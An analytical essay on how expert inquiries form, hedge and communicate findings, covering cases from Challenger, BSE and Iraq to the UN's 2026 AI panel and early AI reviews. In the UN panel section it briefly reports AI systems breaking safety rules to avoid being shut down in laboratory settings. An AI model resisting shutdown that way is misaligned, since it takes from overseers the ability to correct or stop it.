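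Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired Barclay's group, thought an advisory committee should keep to its brief. This makes committees easier to manage but relies on officials knowing what to ask. Whitty suggested that advisers spend about 80 per cent of their time on the government's questions and 20 per cent on questions of their own, and Hallett agreed. Politicians can also help by checking the questions. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists, but that he should have wondered, "Have they asked the right questions?"

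Governments can also copy each other's mistakes. Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* summarises Hallett's second Covid inquiry report, published in November 2025. According to the report, the attempt to contain the virus had already failed by March 2020, but scientific advisers did not suggest a change because they did not know how widely it was spreading. Whitty, the chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. If every country waits for the others, their agreement is little better evidence than one country's judgment.

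Hallett's main remedy for groupthink is the red team, a group of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. She wants red teams to include good critical thinkers who know little about the subject. The idea is sensible, but her own evidence suggests it is not enough. Groups with some features of red teams had already worked on the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and all three still omitted the same scenario. At least one of these groups had little say in what it examined, so red teams also need the freedom to choose their targets.

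Hallett also told ministers to ask for "the debate", not only the consensus. Whitty objected that ministers could not sensibly choose between competing scientific views in the middle of an emergency. Hallett accepts that this may be true, but argues that ministers have time to hear the alternatives before an emergency.

Hallett's other remedies include planning for several scenarios and creating an independent body to bring advice together. Barclay's evidence that nobody was checking for gaps between the committees supports such a body. But if every department relies on the same body, its mistakes will spread to all of them. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), Hallett's second report recommended openly recruiting scientists to SAGE, the group that advises the government during emergencies. This could reduce correlated errors if the recruits have different training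 from the existing members.

### What Feynman's appendix added

A panel can agree on its main findings and still let one member publish additional views. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, a presidential commission investigated. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* treats it as a dissent, although Feynman signed the main report.

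Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He found a similar spread in the estimates for the main engines alone:

| Source of estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
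|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test records. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that running time. He guessed that at least one new kind of failure would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so his guess implied a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet fixed.

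Feynman also showed how managers had come to misread the warnings. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way into a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Tests suggested the seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Engineers had designed the seal not to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they did not understand something.

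The shuttle's later record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39 per cent if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, but less than one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

In the appendix, Feynman looked beyond the cause of the accident and checked whether the same carelessness affected other parts of the shuttle. He found it in the engines but not in the flight software. He published the competing estimates beside the evidence for them, so readers could judge who was right. A single agreed figure would have hidden the gap between the managers' estimates and those of their own engineers, which was itself evidence of a serious problem.

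### Asking experts separately

The simplest way to protect independent judgment is to have members write down their estimates before they talk. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, also keeps answers anonymous, so nobody knows which came from the chair. Experts give estimates and reasons, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two. This is encouraging, but eight studies are not many, and their questions were mostly easier to check than those an inquiry faces.

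Several recent studies of AI risk have used an expert elicitation method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts considered the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model could develop and deploy malware.

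IDEA takes a lot of work over weeks or months. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, and then do a second round.

The method used to combine experts' answers can also decide the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median (the middle value) of the first estimates to limit the influence of outliers. Suppose ten experts put the risk of a disaster at 1 per cent and two put it at 20 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, but the mean is about 4 per cent (50 ÷ 12). If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 3 per cent, an inquiry that used the median would reject it, while one that used the mean would adopt it. Neither method is always better, since the two outliers may be careless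 or may know something the others don't. An inquiry should therefore publish every estimate with the reasons for it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, is the largest recent exercise of this kind. They surveyed 272 experts in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about and estimated the probability of different levels of harm. For 18 of 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

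For dangerous AI capabilities, the experts' average estimate was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows how much the average might have changed if the researchers had surveyed other, similar experts. It would be just as narrow if the experts all shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, where they had little past experience to guide them.

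Showing experts each other's answers can also make their errors more correlated. If several of them revise their estimates towards a mistaken average, they will agree more in the final round without knowing any more. An inquiry that uses the Delphi method should therefore publish the first-round estimates alongside the final ones.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines replacing human expert panels with AI-simulated ones, which takes much less time. But experts simulated by the same language model will probably make similar mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.8, forty of them provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent judges.

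### Giving more weight to better judges

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, proposed in 1991 that panels should weight experts by their performance on test questions from their field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. Experts give a range for each answer, and get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the right answer about as often as they should. Experts whose ranges are badly calibrated may get no weight.

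Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. It beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration with precision. The performance-weighted answers scored higher because they were more precise, but they were less well calibrated, which is a serious drawback for an inquiry that wants to avoid overconfidence.

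An inquiry into AI could ask its members to predict test scores or company announcements over the next three months, then compare their predictions with what happened. This would show which members are overconfident, but not who is best at judging a disaster that has never occurred. An inquiry that gives more weight to members who predict well should therefore also publish results that weight everyone equally.

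### Opposing teams

An inquiry can also assign experts to argue opposing sides instead of asking everyone to be neutral. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made the case for such advocates in 1999. Suppose an inquiry asks one researcher to look for evidence both for and against a new rule on AI, and she gets credit only if her work changes policy. Once she finds a strong argument for the rule, an equally strong argument against it would leave policy unchanged and earn her no credit, so she has a reason to stop looking or to keep quiet about what she finds. With two researchers, one on each side, each gains by finding the arguments that the other would miss.

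Feynman judged the system for checking the space shuttle's software to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested the programs as a hostile customer would, and NASA treated any error the group found as very serious. This worked partly because a tester can demonstrate a software error, whereas two teams arguing about AI risk may have no test that both accept.

Advocates can also hide evidence that hurts their side, so the method works badly when one team controls most of the information. A team arguing for stricter rules would need the same access to safety tests as the developers. Equal teams can make a question look balanced when the evidence mostly favors one side, as equal time at hearings can.

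In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way for researchers with clashing theories to design studies that test their competing predictions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a version with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The other, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12 per cent.

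Neither group moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version published in 2025, refers to the "limits" of the method in its subtitle. But the participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, which is useful even if nobody changes their mind today. An official inquiry could publish a list of these events and check it each year.

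### Minority reports and manufactured dissent

A minority report lets members who disagree explain why. The majority is then under less pressure to water down its findings, because it doesn't need everyone to sign them. Members who can publish a dissent also have less reason to threaten to leave, as industry members of the European Union's expert group reportedly did.

The main objection is that interested parties can manufacture dissent. A company that wanted to delay AI rules could follow the tobacco companies' example and help a friendly expert get onto a panel and write a minority report. Newspapers might then describe an eleven-to-one vote as a split among experts.

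An inquiry can require every dissenter to identify the finding they reject, give their own estimate and reasons, and disclose their interests. The majority can reply in the same document, which should include the number of members who support each view. These rules won't stop a determined lobbyist, but they help readers tell a real argument from an attempt to create doubt. Banning minority reports would not prevent such attempts, because the dissenter could still publish in a newspaper, where nobody has to answer the evidence.

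A dissent that warns of a disaster may deserve attention even if most of the experts think it is wrong. *Big bang, low bar* argues that a little evidence is enough to take such warnings seriously, and criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering". Like other thin evidence, such a warning is a better reason to investigate than to adopt expensive rules, because interested parties can manufacture alarm as well as doubt.

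## How uncertain findings become confident statements

Most people learn what an inquiry found from a summary, a press release or a minister. Each version is shorter than the last, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. Suppose a chapter reports that an AI system found 10 per cent more tumours than doctors did in two English hospitals, and that nobody has tested it elsewhere. The drafter of the summary writes that AI can find 10 per cent more tumours. The press officer writes that it catches cancers doctors miss, and the minister tells parliament that AI is saving lives. Each change looks small, but the chapter provides almost no support for the minister's claim.

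### The assurances about beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. Two years later the government asked a working party led by Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, how the disease might affect people. The members thought BSE had probably come from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people had lived alongside for some two centuries without apparent harm. In February 1989 they reported that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

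A minister needs to know both how likely the disease is to spread to humans and how serious it would be if it did. Suppose "most unlikely" meant a 2 per cent chance, and the disease would kill 10,000 people if it spread to humans. The expected toll would be 200 deaths, which could justify expensive precautions even though the disease would probably never spread to humans. A minister who remembered only "most unlikely" would see little reason to pay for any.

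In November 1989 the government, as a precaution, banned from human food the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord. The following May, officials announced that a pet cat had developed a similar disease, which vets had never recorded in cats. As public alarm grew, the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, declared that "beef can be eaten safely by everyone", including children and hospital patients. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

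In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. This variant has since killed 178 people in Britain. Lord Phillips, a judge, investigated the government's handling of BSE. The agriculture minister announced help for patients and their families on the day the government published his findings, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *BSE Inquiry Report*, 2000).

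Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but he called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. For years people had cited Southwood's report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it offered only a provisional opinion.

Acheson's statement that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses complying with the ban, which was supposed to keep the most infectious organs out of food. With the ban in place, the statement can be defended up to a point, because in everyday speech "safe" rarely means free of all risk. But Phillips found that the government had played down the ban's importance for health when introducing it, and that enforcement was poor. On unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found spinal cord still attached to some carcasses. Workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to worry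 about missing a piece, so the reassurance probably made the ban less effective.

### The dossier on Iraq's weapons

The British government's case against Iraq also omitted how thin the evidence was. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons work since late 1998. On 9 September it judged that Iraq had a chemical and biological weapons capability and that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use it, but warned that intelligence "remains limited" and that much of its paper was based on judgement.

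The government published its dossier 15 days later. In the foreword, Tony Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told parliament the same day that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles.

Lord Butler's review compared the dossier with the classified assessments. The dossier's main judgements were broadly the committee's own, but it did not give readers a clear account of the committee's warnings. Butler called this "a serious weakness". The dossier included a general remark that intelligence rarely gives a complete account of activities a regime wants to hide, but readers could not learn from this that the intelligence on this particular regime was patchy.

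They also repeated a claim that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. The original intelligence seemed to concern battlefield munitions, but the committee had not explained this in its assessment, so the detail was missing before anyone wrote for the public. The *Sun*'s headline the next day was "Brits 45 mins from doom". Butler concluded that the committee should not have used the claim without saying what it was believed to refer to.

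### The UN panel's first report

Butler wanted a clearer separation between assessment and advocacy. On 1 July 2026 the UN launched the first report of its scientific panel on AI, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss how to govern the technology. The timing gave officials a strong reason to mix assessment with advocacy.

In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's forty members are open about its limits. They describe it as a broad consensus in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and commit themselves to revising it. These disclaimers are as general as the one in the Iraq dossier, but the members also list areas where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These are:

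- whether gains in productivity on single tasks will add up across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how far it helps non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technologies
- its use of energy, water and other resources
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether the instruments for governing it work
- how it affects individuals and, through them, society

The list is the most useful guide to the panel's confidence, but it is on page 45 and the executive summary does not repeat it. The table follows six claims from the chapters to the summary and then to *‘The science is here’*, UN News' story about the launch.

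| Subject | Chapters | Executive summary | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | US 75%, China 15%, among the 500 largest known clusters | Same shares, without "known" | Same as summary |
| New kinds of work | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | Left out |
| Automated laboratories | More than ten times the data throughput in materials discovery | More than ten times the speed of materials discovery | Left out |
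| Chatbots and deaths | Court cases allege that chatbots' failures led to deaths | "Linked" to mental health incidents, including documented deaths | Same as summary |
| AI agents | The length of software tasks they can do has doubled every 4.6 to 6.6 months | Will soon do tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if this rate continues | Will soon do them |
| Control of highly autonomous systems | Reliable methods are underdeveloped | Reliable methods are lacking | Same as summary |

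In the sentence on new work, "roughly" became "over", 1940 became 1945, and the mention of the United States was dropped. The last change is the most serious, because the panel itself warns that evidence from rich economies may not apply to the countries where most of the world's workers live.

The claim about laboratories changed meaning. If collecting data takes 40 per cent of the time needed to find a new material, collecting it ten times faster would cut the total time to 64 per cent of what it was (60 + 4). Discovery would then be about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times.

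The deaths in the chatbot cases are documented, but the courts have to decide what caused them. A reader could easily take "linked" and "documented" together to mean that somebody has proved the connection. The panel uses both the cautious and the bolder wording in the same chapter.

The summary included the condition on the forecast about AI agents, but the UN News story left it out. To progress from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a five-day week, agents would need about 2.3 doublings, which would take nine months at the fastest rate the panel mentions and 16 at the slowest. If progress stalled, they might never get there. By December 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the unconditional forecast has partly come true. It was still less well grounded than the panel's version when UN News published it.

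The panel also worded some findings more cautiously in the summary than in the chapters. It reports in one chapter that AI can cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60 per cent in some settings, but in the summary that AI "may have" done so. When describing how AI systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down, the panel specifies that this happened "in laboratory settings" in the summary but not in one chapter that mentions the same behaviour.

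Some speakers at the launch followed the report more closely than others. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. That is close to what the panel wrote, though the lack of a guarantee is little indication of how likely the harm is. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". That judgment depends on values as well as evidence, and the panel had not set a limit on acceptable risk. The news story then added the word "already", which was not in her statement.

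Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere it can displace workers and widen inequality. The panel supports much of this. But Gill called these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", although the panel had summarised other people's research and said it could not yet be confident about the effects on jobs. It cites one study that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark.

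UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and said that "the science is here". The United Nations transcript *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows that he introduced this advice with "let me draw a single lesson" and called it his own message. He also reminded the audience that the report was preliminary. This is close to the separation Butler wanted. UN News quoted the advice but left out the reminder, although the word "preliminary" remained in the report's title.

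The panel's "evidence dilemma" is that governments must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until it is too late. Guterres went further by advising them to act. But the panel had already leaned that way when it wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", despite its mandate not to prescribe policy.

None of this is as serious as the Iraq dossier. Most of the claims made at the launch were close to the wording of the summary. The two clearest factual distortions, on jobs and laboratories, occurred in the report itself, where the panel had full control of the text. A drafter can prevent such slips by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage it comes from and having someone else compare the two.

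### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Even when a qualification survives every stage, readers may not understand it as the writers did. Butler heard that some readers of British intelligence papers thought "indicates" and "shows" marked different strengths of evidence, but the drafters had no agreed glossary and were using ordinary English. The UN panel likewise uses "likely", "may" and "potentially" without defining them.

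The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has a fixed vocabulary, known as calibrated language:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

It also rates confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to the quality and amount of the evidence and how far experts agree. Confidence is different from probability. Anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but an estimate that a new technology has a 50 per cent chance of failing may be little more than a guess.

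In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report that used this vocabulary and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. People tended to put "very likely" well below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" well above 10, even when they could look up the official meanings. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, also found that readers' estimates were too close to 50 per cent. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)", so an inquiry should print them every time.

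The misunderstanding can change a decision. Suppose a safety rule costs 80 units and would prevent a harm worth 100. Experts say the harm is "very likely" without the rule, meaning a 90 per cent chance. The rule would then prevent 90 units of harm on average, so it is worth its cost. A minister who takes "very likely" to mean 70 per cent would expect it to prevent only 70 units and would reject it.

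A summary that combines several findings can still overstate their certainty, even when it uses fixed terms such as "likely". If a forecast depends on three independent findings that each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51 per cent (0.8³). A drafter who sees "likely" beside each finding may well write "likely" beside the forecast too.

### Keeping score

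Numerical probabilities also let outsiders check a panel's record. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who says 50 per cent every time will score 0.25.

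Suppose a panel gives 95 per cent to each of twenty claims and fourteen hold. The squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, for each claim that holds and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each that fails. The panel's Brier score, the average of these errors, is (14 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025) ÷ 20, or about 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every claim 50 per cent. If it had given every claim 70 per cent, it would have scored 0.21. If the claims were independent and each really had a 95 per cent chance of holding, six or more would fail only about once in 3,000 such sets, so a mistake that affected several claims at once would be a better explanation than bad luck.

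The panel could improve its score further by giving its stronger claims higher probabilities than its weaker ones. Suppose it gave 90 per cent to twelve claims, of which eleven held, and 40 per cent to the other eight, of which three held. Its score would be 0.14, with the same fourteen successes. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because a panel that believes a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true can expect its best score by saying so.

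Hardly anyone scores policy findings against what later happens. Most findings contain no probabilities or dates, and a claim that something "may" happen can never be proved wrong. Many inquiries dissolve long before the outcome is known, and their members and sponsors have little to gain from publishing their mistakes. Warnings are even harder to score because they may change what happens. If a panel predicts serious accidents and the government prevents them because of the warning, the prediction will look wrong.

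Better drafting would remove several of these obstacles. Instead of forecasting that AI agents will "soon" do programming tasks that take days or weeks, a panel could write: "There is an 80 per cent probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least one publicly available AI agent will complete half of a named set of programming tasks that take professionals five working days." The panel should also name who will judge the result. For a warning, it could give one probability if the government adopts a particular measure by a certain date and another if it does not, then score only the forecast whose condition is met.

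The UN panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 and could begin it by scoring claims the panel made a year earlier. Someone outside the panel should choose the claims, since members could otherwise pick easy ones.

### Too many hedges

Experts who have seen ministers exaggerate their findings may start to qualify everything. This protects them from blame but can hide firm results.

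The UN panel's account of AI and elections applies the same caveats to an established fact and a disputed claim. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant admitted commissioning the calls. The panel describes them without naming Biden or the state, alongside Romania's annulled presidential election, where the role of a social media platform is still disputed. It then says that some experts associate such examples with AI-enabled interference, that others contest this, and that each case involves "significant nuance". Readers cannot tell from this that someone did use a cloned voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. It remains uncertain how many people stayed home because of the calls.

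The panel makes the opposite mistake in an earlier chapter of the United Nations report, where it refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". That claim is much stronger than anything in its detailed account of the same subject. A better version would have stated as fact that the cloned voice was used, given the evidence for any effect on turnout and put the doubts about Romania in the sentence about Romania.

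The IPCC allows its authors to drop qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2021 they wrote that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Adding a probability would have suggested a doubt they did not have.

Excessive caution also worsens a panel's Brier score. A panel that gives 60 per cent to twenty claims, of which nineteen prove true, scores 0.17. It would have scored about 0.05, which is better, if it had said 95 per cent. The cautious panel would probably escape criticism, since nearly everything it called more likely than not came true. But a minister who needed to be 80 per cent sure before acting would not have acted on any of the nineteen true claims.

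## How findings about AI are overtaken by the technology

An inquiry's findings describe the evidence up to a certain date, so a report that states its confidence correctly can still mislead a minister who reads it two years later. Two of the earliest official reviews of AI, an American one from 1966 and a British one from 1973, were mostly right about the machines of their day, but officials used them to decide what to fund long afterwards.

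### Machine translation in 1966

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had spent about ten years funding computer programs to translate foreign languages, mainly Russian. At the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The other members who served to the end were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

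The agencies mostly wanted practical results, so ALPAC compared machines with human translators. *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that human translation was plentiful and often cheap. Agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, so even a free and perfect machine could not have saved more.

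In 1962, after eight years of work, a machine translation project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output. The corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. A 1965 study tested how well people could read Russian documents that the US Air Force's system had translated, with and without human correction. The table compares their results with those of people who read human translations.

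| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

A machine translation that is slow to read adds a cost for every reader. If it saves $100 but wastes $5 worth of each reader's time, the saving disappears at 20 readers. The committee similarly estimated that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers, according to *ALPAC report*, a history of the episode by the translation company Pangeanic.

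The members concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". The evidence supported both claims, since the second covered only the immediate future.

Their view of demand has aged worse. Requests to one subsidised translation programme were five times what it could supply, but the members refused to count this as a shortage because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That was a fair reason not to hire more translators in 1966, but it also implied that demand would grow if machines ever made translation nearly free, as they since have. People now use machines to translate menus, websites and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate. An inquiry that compares a new technology with the existing market will miss uses that only become worthwhile at a much lower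 price.

The committee recommended cutting support for short-term translation projects, but it did not want the government to abandon research on language and computers. Some of the report's reviewers feared that officials who read it on its own would do that, so Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, added a letter passing on Pierce's proposal to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. Pierce argued that small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive in the past" and that researchers needed large dictionaries and collections of text. The systems that eventually translated well learned from enormous collections of text, so his advice was better than the part of the report that people remember.

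US government support for machine translation almost disappeared for about a decade. The cuts did wide damage because most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale translation, as Hutchins (1996) points out. But the committee may get too much of the blame. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, found that only a few American institutions still had translation projects, so some had probably closed before it was published. Pangeanic notes that work continued at a few places, such as Wayne State University.

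### One mathematician's view of AI

In Britain, one person wrote the review. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help judging requests for AI grants, so he asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that he had agreed to describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. As an outsider he had no grants to protect, but because he worked alone, there were no fellow members to correct him.

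Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, C was the use of computers to study the brain, and B was the attempt to connect the two, chiefly by building robots. He thought A and C were respectable and B was a disappointment. According to *Lighthill report*, an encyclopedia article, he expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

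His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If each player in a board game has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking ten moves ahead means checking 30¹⁰ positions, or about 590 trillion. A computer that checks 1,000 positions a second would need about 19,000 years. A computer 30 times as fast could look only one move further ahead in the same time.

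Lighthill was right that general methods which solved toy problems failed on larger ones, but he took arithmetic that was correct for the worst methods as a limit on the field. A program doesn't have to check every position. With alpha-beta pruning, a technique programmers already used in 1973, it can skip lines of play that one side would avoid. In the best case this cuts the 590 trillion positions to about 49 million, which the same slow computer could check in under 14 hours. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could examine 200 million positions a second.

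The council published Lighthill's survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended category B as a subject in its own right. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI mattered mainly for understanding the mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science". Donald Michie, who led robotics research at Edinburgh, defended work like his own. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham was more sympathetic to Lighthill.

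McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He also objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's real subject, the study of how anything solves problems and reaches goals. He noted that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers, which made the survey hard to check.

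The replies did not save the field's funding. According to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Large sums returned only in 1983, when ministers launched a £350 million computing programme, partly because Japan had announced one. The council may have been ready to cut AI before Lighthill wrote his survey, so it may have used the survey more to justify the cuts than to decide on them.

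### Eighteen months at thirteenfold a year

ALPAC's members finished their report in August 1965 and the Academy published it in 1966. The delay did little harm because machine translation had hardly changed in the meantime. Inquiries into AI now work at a similar speed, but the technology changes much faster.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about 47-fold (13 × √13) in 18 months. Suppose an inquiry finds that a dangerous task takes $1 million of computing and concludes that only large organisations can afford it. If a law based on its report takes effect 18 months after the inquiry stops collecting evidence, the task would by then cost about $21,000.

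Eighteen months is a realistic delay. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a group of academic advisers on AI in September 2024. The group took nearly a year to report, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. Newsom signed the law that followed in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The rate at which costs fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems from two mathematics tests fell 24.5-fold a year for one test and 3.23-fold for the other. Over 18 months, those rates would cut costs by factors of about 121 and 6. Even at the slower rate, a cost of $1 million would fall to about $170,000. These are the costs of running models on tests, and a criminal may also need skills, materials or accomplices that have not become cheaper.

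Falling costs also change who has a capability. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip lag the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If an inquiry examines only a handful of leading companies, hobbyists may be able to run models as capable as the ones it studied by the time its recommendations become law.

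### Counting operations

The compute threshold is the most consequential number that experts have given AI legislators. Training a model takes a huge number of simple calculations, called operations, and a law with a compute threshold applies only to models whose training took more than a set number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ for most models until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also uses 10²⁶.

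Officials set both thresholds near the most computing developers had used by 2023. Outside estimates put only one or two models above 10²⁵, and none above 10²⁶. Nobody had shown that danger begins at either number. The thresholds were attractive for practical reasons, since a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and small companies can't afford enough of it to cross either threshold by accident.

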